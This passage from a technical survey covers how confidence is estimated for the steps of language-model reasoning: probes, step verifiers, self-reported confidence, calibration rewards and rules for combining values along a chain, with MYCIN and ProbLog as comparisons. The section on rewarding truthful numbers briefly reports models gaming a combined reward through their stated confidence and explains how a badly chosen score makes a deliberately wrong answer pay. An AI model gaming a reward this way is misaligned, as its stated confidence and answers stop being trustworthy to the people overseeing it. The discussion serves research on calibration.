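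The labels make this an estimate of whether a step is true, but Chen and colleagues tested its calibration only on final answers to questions the model answered without intermediate steps. With LLaMA2-13B-Chat, the predictor's ECE was between 0.018 and 0.037 on four sets of questions, compared with 0.167 to 0.284 for average token probability. On the science questions in SciQ, token probability ranked the answers slightly better than the predictor (AUROC 0.949 against 0.937) but was less well calibrated (ECE 0.223 against 0.018).

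The predictor also helped choose between candidate steps during reasoning. Combined with token probability, it raised LLaMA2-13B's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.9% to 42.8%. This suggests that it ranks steps usefully, but steps marked 0.8 might still be true much more or less than 80% of the time.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained two probes and tested them on more than 200,000 steps from three models, counting each sentence as a step. One probe estimates whether the current step introduces something wrong or unsupported, and the other estimates whether earlier errors have corrupted the reasoning so far. This distinction applies to "Allen is 110 now", which introduces no new mistake even though the reasoning has been wrong since the model misread the total.

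The probe for individual steps had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.93. Its accuracy was highest on the DeepSeek model, at 92.7%, but only about 14% of that model's steps were labelled as errors, so calling every step correct would score about 86%. Another language model, Claude 4.5, labelled the steps, and human experts checked a sample of the labels. The probe may therefore have learned some of Claude's labelling errors.

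A probe adds very little computation once trained, but it requires access to the model's hidden states and a set of labelled examples. A probe trained on one model normally doesn't work on another.

### Trained step verifiers

A process reward model is a separate model trained to score each step of a solution from the text alone. Given the question Q and the steps up to the current one, it calculates

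c = f(Q, s₁, …, sᵢ).

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an early paper, released a collection of step labels called PRM800K and showed that feedback on individual steps can improve reasoning, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). People produced the labels, which made them expensive. A later system, Math-Shepherd, produced labels automatically. It had a model continue each partial solution several times and used the share of continuations that reached the known answer as the step's label, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

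The change of method also changed what the score means. A verifier trained on human judgements estimates whether a step is correct, whereas Math-Shepherd estimates whether the final answer will be correct. If the model was already heading towards a wrong answer, a true but useless step could get a high score from the human-trained verifier and a low one from Math-Shepherd.

Researchers often test verifiers on ProcessBench, in which the verifier must find the first error in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. The score, as *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one for solutions with errors and one for solutions without. On the benchmark's GSM8K problems, Math-Shepherd correctly cleared 91.7% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 32.4% of the faulty ones, for a score of 47.9. Across all of ProcessBench,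 Zhang and colleagues report these averages:

| Verifier | Average score |
|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 31.5 |
| GenPRM-7B, which writes an analysis before judging | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B, which also reads the later steps | 75.8 |
| OpenAI's o1-mini, a general model asked to act as judge | 87.9 |

The specialised verifiers have improved greatly, but they are small models, and a general reasoning model from 2024 still beats them. Access to later steps helps GPRM avoid marking a harmless detour as an error. In one analysis, this access reduced the share of cases in which the verifier picked the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%. But GPRM can't score a step as soon as the model writes it, unless software first generates a continuation.

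ProcessBench doesn't test calibration, because the verifier only has to output a step. Park and colleagues compared verifiers' scores with success probabilities they estimated from continuations. The scores were often too high, especially for weak models and difficult problems. One likely reason is that the verifier's input doesn't specify which model will continue the solution.

The simplest remedy is to rescale all the scores with a formula fitted to past results. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports that three standard forms of rescaling had limited effect, and Park and colleagues also found rescaling inadequate. They instead retrained the verifier's last layer to predict a range for the true success probability. The lower end of the range, which a cautious engineer can use, might be a value that the true probability should exceed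 in 90% of cases.

### How the methods compare

An engineer can also ask the model to state its own confidence, as a number or in words. This takes only a few tokens and works with any model that can follow the instruction.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost for each step | What the value is closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the tokens | Almost none | The model would write it again |
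| Resampled continuations | Ability to continue from a chosen text | N continuations | The model would write it again, or would give the same final answer |
| Probe | Hidden states | Almost none after training | Whatever the training labels describe |
| Step verifier | Text | One run of a second model, longer if it writes an analysis | Whatever the training labels describe |
| Self-report | Text | A few tokens | Whatever the prompt asks about |

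In the largest comparison, *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested estimators of confidence in final answers. They collected 347,496 traces from six open-weight models with about 4 to 33 billion parameters. They trained the estimators on ten sets of questions and tested them on six others, covering medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general reasoning. They left out resampling because generating several long traces for every question would have taken too much computation.

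A separate language model that read the whole trace as text had the best AUROC, 0.672. The best method based on hidden states reached 0.659, a method based on token probabilities reached 0.639, and self-report reached 0.603. ECE ranged from 0.148 to 0.279, and self-report had the highest. These results are much worse than those of Chen and colleagues' predictor, perhaps because the traces were long and the test questions came from different collections than the training questions.

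No method was best at both ranking and calibration, which Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe as a persistent trade-off. Their leading methods show little sign of a trade-off, though, since the one with the lowest ECE had an AUROC of 0.670, only 0.002 below the best. More elaborate designs didn't reliably help, which suggests that the hidden states the researchers used may not contain enough information about whether the answer is right.

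### Confidence at later steps

Zhao found that confidence values based on token probabilities became less accurate as a solution progressed, with the expected calibration error (ECE) rising from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. However, Zhao had no labels for individual steps and counted every step as correct if the final answer was correct, so a correct step counted as wrong if the solution later failed. The study therefore measured how well confidence at each step predicted whether the final answer would be correct.

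The formula also explains much of the rise. Zhao averaged the logarithms of a step's token probabilities and converted the average ℓ into σ(ℓ + 1.5). Since ℓ is at most 0, the result can't exceed σ(1.5), or 0.818. At the first step, all 300 values were between 0.802 and 0.818, so the ECE was close to the difference between 0.81 and the share of problems the model solved, 63%. Zhao notes that average confidence stayed nearly constant at later steps, so an ECE of 0.312 implies that only about half of the eight-step solutions reached the correct answer. Longer solutions probably belonged to harder problems, and a nearly constant confidence value couldn't reflect that difficulty.

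Only 42 solutions were that long according to one of the paper's tables, and 25 according to another. Other formulas for converting the same token probabilities gave an ECE between 0.133 and 0.265 at the first step, although they all ranked the solutions identically. The choice of formula changed the ECE about as much as seven further steps did.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) also measured confidence against the outcome of the whole task, using the confidence that agents reported during long tasks. Halfway through, the agents' average confidence was 77%, but they went on to complete only 31% of the tasks, for an ECE of 0.463. By the end, their confidence had dropped to 65% and the ECE to 0.342, which still left them far too confident.

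Lu and colleagues had labels for individual steps, so their results come closer to showing how confidence in a step changes with depth. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the AUROC of their step probes fell from about 0.89 in the first third of a trace to 0.82 in the last. Yet at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the probes detected more than 80% of errors in the last third but only about a third of those in the first, because early errors were rarer and left weaker signs. An engineer who applies the same threshold throughout a record would miss most early errors, even though more steps depend on them than on later ones.

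## Limits of the confidence a model reports about itself

Asking the model is the easiest way to get a confidence value from a commercial system that returns only text. People can read a number such as 0.7 or a word such as "probably" without knowing how it was computed.

Self-reported confidence describes the model's state only if the model has an internal degree of confidence, can access it, and has learned to report it accurately. A model that fails any of these conditions could still produce a plausible number.

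### From P(True) to stated numbers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. Their confidence measure, P(True), was the probability a model gave to the reply "True". Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they knew an answer before proposing one, but these predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

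P(True) is a token probability, so a user who sees only text can't obtain it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) summarises the first studies of confidence stated in text. In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence, using its measured accuracy as the target. A year later, Tian and colleagues found that the confidence stated by models trained on human feedback was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Later studies found that stated confidence was too high.

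In recent studies, self-reported confidence ranges from an excellent predictor of correctness to a useless one. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 100 general-knowledge questions. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among three further answers. But the models made only nine and eight errors, so each error accounts for more than a tenth of the score. Rewording the request for confidence without changing its meaning changed the reported value by 0.04 to 0.08 on average and moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

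Self-reported confidence did much worse on the long traces and specialist questions in Khanmohammadi and colleagues' comparison. Small models often give no usable signal. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

Some models state confidences that rank their answers well but are inaccurate as probabilities. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model that predicts news events. Its predictions came true 70% of the time when its stated confidence was 0.93, and 44% of the time when it was 0.75. A probe on the model's hidden states was much better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044 against 0.093, but ranked the predictions no better. The stated confidences were therefore about as informative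 as the probe's, and a formula fitted to past results could correct much of their error. Such a formula wouldn't have helped on questions from one unfamiliar news source, where the AUROC of the stated confidences fell to 0.587.

### Whether there is one internal confidence to report

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared how sure models sound with how sure they appear to be internally. They scored each step s of a trace with the formula

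F(s) = 1 − |D(s) − C(s)|,

where D is how decisive the wording sounds and C is an internal estimate of confidence, both from 0 to 1. If "Allen is probably 99 now" has a D of 0.69 and a C of 0.97, its faithfulness is 0.72. The formula compares words with internal confidence and doesn't consider whether Allen is 99.

A second language model rated the decisiveness of each step. Its ratings correlated strongly with human ratings for short answers (0.88) and less strongly for longer texts (0.63). For C, the researchers used three estimators:

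- A hidden-state estimator averages the probabilities of a step's tokens, uses hidden states to select the tokens most related to the previous step, and carries over some confidence from earlier steps.
- DeepConf supplies a score, which the researchers divided by 8 and capped at 1.
- A resampling estimator compares ten continuations with the original step.

The seven models had between 7 billion and 671 billion parameters. The five datasets covered competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (SuperGPQA), expert questions from many fields (HLE), law (LegalBench) and reasoning about stories (MuSR). Only two models, QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, ran on all five. The other models served in narrower comparisons.

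They scored each dataset by sorting the traces by internal confidence, dividing them into groups of equal size and averaging the groups' faithfulness, giving more weight to groups that covered a wider range of confidence. With ordinary prompts, the two models scored 0.71 to 0.79 using the hidden-state estimator and DeepConf, and 0.65 to 0.71 using resampling.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long traces. These are the results on SuperGPQA:

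| Measure | Before reasoning training | After reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness of the wording | 0.804 | 0.463 |
| Internal confidence, hidden-state estimator | 0.841 | 0.888 |
| Internal confidence, DeepConf | 0.739 | 0.787 |
| Dataset faithfulness, hidden-state estimator | 0.821 | 0.529 |
| Dataset faithfulness, DeepConf | 0.797 | 0.602 |
| Typical output length in tokens | 800 | 7,300 |

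The trained model used words such as "maybe" and "wait" more often and sounded much less sure, although neither estimate of its internal confidence fell. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, and its faithfulness on SuperGPQA fell from 0.884 to 0.642 under the hidden-state estimator.

Prompts didn't fix the mismatch. One prompt asked models to express their confidence according to their own perception. A longer version also told the model that it had "precise awareness" of its uncertainty and listed phrases with values, from "almost certain" (0.92) to "almost no chance" (0.07). On average, the prompts left faithfulness almost unchanged, although they often made the answers more accurate. With the longer prompt, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 77% of the AIME problems instead of 63%, while its faithfulness went from 0.788 to 0.780.

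The estimators disagreed widely about the same text. For individual steps, the rank correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence was 0.445 with DeepConf, 0.210 with the hidden-state estimator and 0.163 with resampling. In one trace about a legal question, the wording had an average decisiveness of 0.565, while the three estimates of internal confidence were 0.676, 0.726 and 0.880. The trace would therefore be rated fairly faithful or rather unfaithful depending on the estimator.

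Because these estimates disagree, one could object that none is clearly the model's true confidence, and that a low score may reflect a poor estimator instead of a misleading model. Gani and colleagues acknowledge that models may have no single uncertainty signal independent of how researchers measure it.

The objection is strong because all three estimators mainly measure whether the model would write the same words again. If a model writes "Allen might be 99", a high token probability can mean that it was very likely to write "might". A model trained on thousands of hesitant traces may write hesitant phrases predictably, and would then show low decisiveness and high internal confidence even if it doubted its conclusion. Resampling has a similar problem. On one MuSR question, QwQ-32B gave a wrong answer after three steps and got a confidence of 1.000 because the continuations made the same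 mistake. The DeepSeek model answered correctly after 147 steps and got 0.535.

High faithfulness isn't necessarily good. Before reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.914 for faithfulness on AIME because its answers sounded almost completely certain (0.974) and its token probabilities were also high. The comparison omits accuracy, so the more cautious wording after training might have been closer to the models' true chance of being right.

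The paired comparison still shows that training can change how sure a model sounds without a matching change in its token probabilities, so a reader can't infer one from the other. The objection doesn't make self-reported confidence reliable, because if a model's internal signals conflict, its stated confidence can't reflect all of them. An engineer has to find out which one it reflects.

### Whether models can read their own confidence

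A model could produce its stated confidence from an internal signal or make up a number when asked. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these happens, mainly with Gemma 3 27B on general-knowledge questions. The model gave a short answer, followed by a line break, and then rated its confidence. At the line break, it had not yet read the request for a rating.

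The researchers took the hidden state at the line break from a run with low stated confidence and inserted it into a run with high stated confidence. The rating fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. The reverse swap raised it. Changing the hidden state at the next token had no such effect. They also prevented the model from attending to the question and answer while it produced the rating, and this changed the rating no more often than a control did. The model had apparently formed its assessment just after answering and retrieved it later.

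Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in the model's stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%, so stated confidence is more than a summary of token probabilities. However, the average token probability separated right from wrong answers slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. Stated confidence can therefore reflect a real internal signal and still be a mediocre estimate of whether an answer is right.

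A better signal may exist elsewhere in the hidden states. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a direction in the hidden states (a weighted sum of their numbers) that tracked how often the model was right, with a correlation of 0.80. Another direction tracked the confidence the model stated. The two were almost at right angles, so a change along one barely affects the other.

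Self-reported confidence can also miss errors made earlier in a chain, which matter more for a record of intermediate results than errors on trivia questions do. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic problems in which an earlier step sometimes contained a wrong value. Probes distinguished the altered problems from the unaltered ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. When required to give a confidence score, the models used only two values, and answers with the low score were wrong about as often as answers with the high one.

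The results only partly support the title's suggestion that the models knew about the error but didn't report it. The same probes couldn't predict whether the wrong value would spoil an answer the model would otherwise have got right (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53), so they found no useful forecast of failure that the model could have reported. The models were also weak at the task, solving only 23% to 31% of the unaltered problems in their standard mode.

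Confidence is one case of a wider question, whether models can report their internal states at all. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the hidden-state pattern for a concept into a model and asked about its internal state. Models sometimes noticed the insertion and named the concept, although the procedure is unlike anything they encounter in ordinary use. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) lists Lindsey's four conditions for calling a report introspective:

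- The report describes the internal state correctly.
- A change in the state would change the report.
- The influence stays inside the network, so the model isn't inferring its state from text it has already written.
- The model represents the state as its own state instead of translating it directly into words.

The swaps at the line break are good evidence that stated confidence depends on an internal state, but they don't show that the model represents this state as its own confidence. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process is introspection in a stronger sense.

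Other states produce almost no reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers inserted a pattern for pain that changed models' behaviour and remained readable in the hidden states where the answer forms. They could train a model to name the state without error. Without that training, none of their ways of asking produced more reports than matched controls, except in one case, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points. A state can thus influence a model and be available to it without the model reporting it.

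Asking a model about its internal state may also change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they were, and measured the same states with probes before and after the question. Where ratings and probes were clearly associated, probe readings taken before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, and readings taken after it explained 13.6%. A neutral question about the length of the last reply shifted the readings as much as a question about feelings. The study didn't cover confidence, which may behave differently, since Gemma's assessment formed before anyone asked for it. An engineer who interrupts a trace to request a confidence value should still do so on a copy of the trace.

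### Rewarding truthful numbers

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward for correct answers. If a model has a 0.7 chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.7 whether it states a confidence of 0.7, 1 or 0. This reward therefore does not train the model to state its true chance of being right.

A proper scoring rule provides one, because the expected score is best when the stated confidence equals the true chance. The Brier score has this property. For a true chance p and a stated confidence q, its expected loss is

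p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. If p is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.21, and stating 1 gives 0.30.

The Brier score alone would be a dangerous reward, because a model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and have no loss at all. Damani and colleagues therefore subtract the Brier loss from a reward of 1 for a right answer. The expected reward is then

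p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

When the model reports q truthfully, this equals p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. An answer with a 0.7 chance of being right scores 0.49 on average, and a deliberately wrong one scores 0.

Not every proper scoring rule works in this combination. The logarithmic score penalises a wrong answer given with confidence q by −ln(1 − q), which has no upper limit. A truthful model with a 0.5 chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, but it would earn 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) also reports cases on practical datasets in which models exploited a combined reward through their stated confidence.

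The reward also needs a precise target. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state one confidence before it reasons and another afterwards. The first estimates how often the model would solve the problem, and the second estimates how likely its answer is to be right. Confidence estimates during the reasoning, which a record of intermediate results would need, remain future work.

### Whether the calibration carries over

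Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two articles. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They tested the model on six other question sets covering general knowledge, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Version of the model | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on the new sets | AUROC on the new sets |
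|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate model to estimate confidence | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Rewarded for right answers and truthful confidence | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Calibration improved greatly on the training task, and accuracy was only slightly lower, at 62.1% instead of 63.0%. Part of the improvement carried over beyond the training task, but an ECE of 0.21 is still large, and on unfamiliar questions the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1.

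Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used an algebraically identical reward to train the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct only on mathematics, then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The training lowered the model's confidence on this unfamiliar subject, and its calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.459. But it answered only 6% of the questions correctly, and the remaining error implies that its average reported confidence was still far too high, at roughly 50%.

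A model's reported confidence can also remain coarse after calibration training. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that, on programming tasks, models trained this way still mostly reported the same few values for both right and wrong answers.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to insert a marker at any step where its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. If p is the chance of a right answer, the marker gives a higher expected score when 3.5p is greater than 5p − 2(1 − p), that is, when p is below 0.57.

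After training, 59% of wrong answers came with a marker, up from 38%. The markers appeared throughout the traces, but the reward doesn't depend on their position. It trains the model to signal that an answer is at risk, but doesn't directly train it to mark the step that caused the risk.

Wu and colleagues tested numerical confidence in individual steps. Their model reasoned privately and then wrote a solution in separate steps, each with a confidence value and a short justification. The steps had no labels during training, so the researchers treated the lowest value as the confidence in the whole solution and rewarded that value according to the final answer. To get a good reward for a wrong solution, the model had to give at least one step a low value.

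They tested this on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, with GPT-5 judging whether each step was correct. The training reduced the calibration error for steps from 0.456 to 0.258 and raised the AUROC from 0.617 to 0.788. Gemini-2.5-Pro, without this training, had a lower calibration error of 0.130, but mainly because 89% of its steps were right. Its AUROC was 0.719, so its stated confidence did contain some information about which steps were correct. The researchers therefore overstate the case somewhat when they say that a step's accuracy was nearly independent of its stated confidence for the leading models of 2025 in this test.

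The improvement applies to the steps of a finished solution. Wu and colleagues excluded the private reasoning because correctness and confidence are ambiguous there. For example, a step that rightly identifies an earlier mistake is correct but may make success less likely.

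## Combining confidence values along a chain

Engineers usually combine the confidence values of a chain's steps by multiplying them. The chain rule of probability shows when this is correct. The conditional probability P(B | A) is defined as P(A and B) / P(A), so P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B | A). Let Yₜ mean that step t is right. Applying the same rule step by step gives

P(Y₁, …, Y_T) = P(Y₁) · P(Y₂ | Y₁) · P(Y₃ | Y₁, Y₂) · … · P(Y_T | Y₁, …, Y_{T−1}).

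The probability that every step in a chain is right is the product of each step's probability of being right if all the earlier ones are. With twenty steps at 0.98 each, that product is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67.

In the sample record for the ages problem, each value is instead the probability that its statement is true, so the 0.97 for "Allen is 99 now" already allows for mistakes in the earlier entries. Multiplying the four values gives 0.90, although the record gives the answer 0.96, because the doubt about the 18 shares enters the product four times. If each entry can be true only when the one before it is true, the correct factor for each entry after the first is its value divided by the previous entry's value, which is 0.96 / 0.97 for the last entry. The four factors then multiply to 0.96. A verifier that judges only whether a step follows from the previous ones comes closer to producing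 such factors.

### When the product is wrong

Even with the right factors, the product is the probability that every step is right, and a model can reach the right answer despite a wrong step. It may correct the mistake, or the answer may not need the step, as with a remark that 162 is even. Suppose a run without errors always gives the right answer. If R is the probability of such a run and r is the chance that a run with at least one error still ends correctly, then

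P(right answer) = R + (1 − R) · r.

With R = 0.67 and r = 0.3, the answer has a 0.77 chance of being right.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* provides data on r from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents had up to 50 steps to finish a task. A step counted as right if it didn't increase the distance to the goal, as measured by an expert planning program. After their first wrong step, agents recovered the lost distance in about 60% of episodes, but they completed the task in only 10% with one model and 8% with another, because the recovery had used too many of their steps. A model that corrects an arithmetic error in a trace uses only a few extra tokens, so r is probably higher there.

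A second problem arises when an engineer multiplies the steps' overall success rates instead of the conditional factors. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time, depending on the same coin toss. The product is 0.25. If both succeed on heads, the true probability that both are right is 0.5, and if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it is 0. A confidence value of 0.5 for each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ,

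P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Without the correlations, the success rates determine only a range for the probability that every step is right. If twenty steps are each right 98% of the time, that probability is 0.60 when no run contains more than one error and 0.98 when all the errors fall in the same runs. Multiplying the success rates gives 0.67, which is near the bottom of this range. In ALFWorld, errors tended to occur together. With Qwen3.5-9B, the success rates of the first 20 steps multiplied to 0.490, but the measured probability that all 20 were right was 0.622. Over 50 steps, the product was 0.139 and the measured probability was 0.274.

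Overconfidence has the opposite effect. If the true factor is 0.95 and the model reports 0.98, the product over twenty steps is 0.67 instead of 0.36. The same researchers had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the products. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence affected the product about ten times as much as the correlation did. A formula fitted to the same confidence values removed most of the error, so fitting a formula can work better than multiplying when there are enough labelled runs.

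A product of values below 1 also falls with every step, even when nothing has gone wrong. In ALFWorld, the running product of the confidences that agents stated at each step predicted success with an AUROC of 0.732 for one model and 0.662 for the other. A baseline that only counted the steps taken so far scored 0.755 and 0.768. On a much shorter question-answering task, the product scored higher than the step count (0.630 against 0.562).

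### Minimums and averages

Consider a chain of four steps with confidence values of 0.95, 0.3, 0.95 and 0.95. Common rules for combining them give very different results:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Product | 0.26 |
| Minimum | 0.30 |
| Geometric mean | 0.71 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.79 |
| Recurrent average with weight 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Last value | 0.95 |

If these values are overall success rates, the probability that all four steps are right must be between 0.15 and 0.30. The minimum of the four values, 0.30, is the top of that range, and it equals the probability if the other steps fail only in runs where the weak step also fails. The last four results are far too high to be this probability, though they could still be useful for ranking solutions.

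Researchers who train step verifiers often need such a ranking. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines three scores for a whole solution: its lowest step score, its average step score and its last step's score. *SCAN* (2025) mainly selects the solution whose lowest step score is highest, but got better results by adding up the lowest step scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and choosing the answer with the highest total. For agents, *AdaRubric* (2026) uses a weighted average by default and reserves the minimum for safety-critical tasks, where any failed step is disqualifying.

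The rule also affects what a model learns when training rewards the combined value. Wu and colleagues point out that the product, unlike the minimum, lets a model express suitably low confidence in a wrong solution without marking any step as doubtful. For example, ten steps with a confidence of 0.8 each multiply to 0.11.

The recurrent average comes from Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*. For each step, their method uses the network's attention weights to select the tokens most closely connected to the previous step, and averages the probabilities of those tokens. This gives a local confidence qᵢ. The method then updates a running value:

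pᵢ = δqᵢ + (1 − δ)pᵢ₋₁,

where p₁ = q₁ and δ is a weight between 0 and 1. The last running value is the confidence in the answer. With δ = 0.5, the example chain gives 0.95, 0.625, 0.79 and 0.87. The weak second step counts for only an eighth of the result, and its share halves with every further step.

Mao and Venkat tested the method on mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance examination and on questions about cause and effect. These are the calibration errors, with the best of six other methods for comparison:

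| Model and questions | Recurrent Confidence Chain | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.036 | 0.101 |
| Qwen3-8B, cause and effect | 0.051 | 0.064 |
| Gemma3-12B, mathematics | 0.051 | 0.095 |
| Gemma3-12B, cause and effect | 0.110 | 0.101 |

The method was best calibrated in three of the four settings. However, Mao and Venkat introduced it to stop confident later steps from hiding an early step with very low confidence, and the formula does little to prevent that. They found that weights between 0.2 and 0.6 usually worked best, and every weight in that range gives the example chain a final value between 0.85 and 0.89. Discounting a weak step is reasonable if the model has since checked or replaced it, but the formula discounts it at the same rate if the model has simply built on it. Mao and Venkat also report no AUROC, so it is unclear how well the values separate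 right answers from wrong ones.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Combining values gets harder when a conclusion has several derivations. In the refund dispute, the customer qualifies if the policy covers damaged items (A) and either the photo (B1) or the courier's report (B2) shows damage. Suppose A has a probability of 0.8, B1 and B2 each have 0.9, and all three are independent. Each derivation then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

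If the two derivations were independent, the probability that at least one holds would be

0.72 + 0.72 − 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.92.

This can't be right, because neither derivation works without the policy, which has only a 0.8 chance of applying. The error is in the last term, which should be the probability that both derivations hold. That requires A, B1 and B2, and A needs to be true only once:

0.72 + 0.72 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.79.

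However many further pieces of evidence of damage the customer sends, the correct value never exceeds 0.8. The mistaken formula approaches 1.

MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, used a formula of the same form as the mistaken one. When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive certainty factors x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y − xy. These factors ranged from −1 to 1 and represented changes in belief, not probabilities. When a rule required several premises to hold together, MYCIN used the lowest of their factors. If both refund rules had a factor of 1, MYCIN would have given each derivation 0.8 and the conclusion 0.96, which is even higher than the 0.92 above.

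Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, showed that such a system must assume that the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. It must also assume that the network of rules forms a tree, which excludes shared premises like A. In practice, these assumptions rarely hold. Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* (2016) gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people had died after the Chernobyl disaster. Three reports from one source are much weaker evidence than three independent reports, but the certainty-factor formula treats them alike.

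Heckerman's other main example concerns a burglar alarm that earthquakes can also set off. News of an earthquake makes it more likely that the alarm has sounded but also provides an innocent explanation for it, so a person would think a burglary less likely. A system with the rule "if alarm, then burglary" would raise its confidence in a burglary, because the rule applies in the same way whatever the evidence for the alarm is.

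MYCIN's designers knew about many of these problems. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, describes a January 1976 memo in which Shortliffe set out five alternatives and favoured one that included the prior probability of each hypothesis. The designers never built it, partly for lack of time but mostly because MYCIN already made excellent decisions. Some also preferred a method that required experts to estimate only one number per rule.

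MYCIN's developers changed the formula for combining supporting and opposing evidence when it caused wrong conclusions. The original formula subtracted the strength of the opposing evidence from that of the supporting evidence. Eight or nine supporting rules could raise a hypothesis to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 then reduced it to 0.199, just below the 0.2 that MYCIN required to use it. From about 1977, the program divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two strengths, which gives 0.199 / 0.2, or more than 0.99.

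This is a reasonable defence of MYCIN as a program for choosing treatments. It had to find a group of likely organisms, and the chapter concedes that there would have been reason to doubt the method if MYCIN had needed to pick the single best diagnosis. The defence doesn't extend to a record whose confidence values are meant to be probabilities. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which Shortliffe later co-wrote with Heckerman, recommends replacing certainty factors with belief networks. A belief network is a graph that shows which propositions directly influence which others, with probabilities attached to those influences, so it can represent the fact that three news reports share one source.

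### Calculating from the derivations

Another way to avoid double counting is to delay the arithmetic until all the derivations are known. ProbLog, a logic programming language, works this way. A programmer writes ordinary if-then rules and attaches probabilities to the basic facts, which ProbLog treats as independent unless the program states otherwise. To answer a question, it does the following:

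1. It finds every derivation of the conclusion and records which uncertain facts each one uses, as in the provenance expression A·B1 + A·B2.
2. It rewrites the expression as alternatives that can't be true together. Here these are "A and B1" and "A and B2 but not B1".
3. It adds their probabilities: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.79.

DeepProbLog extends this by letting a neural network supply some of the probabilities. For example, a network can estimate which digits appear in two images of handwritten digits, and a logic rule can then add them. The calculation also shows how changing each probability would affect the result, so the network can learn to read digits from examples labelled only with the sum.

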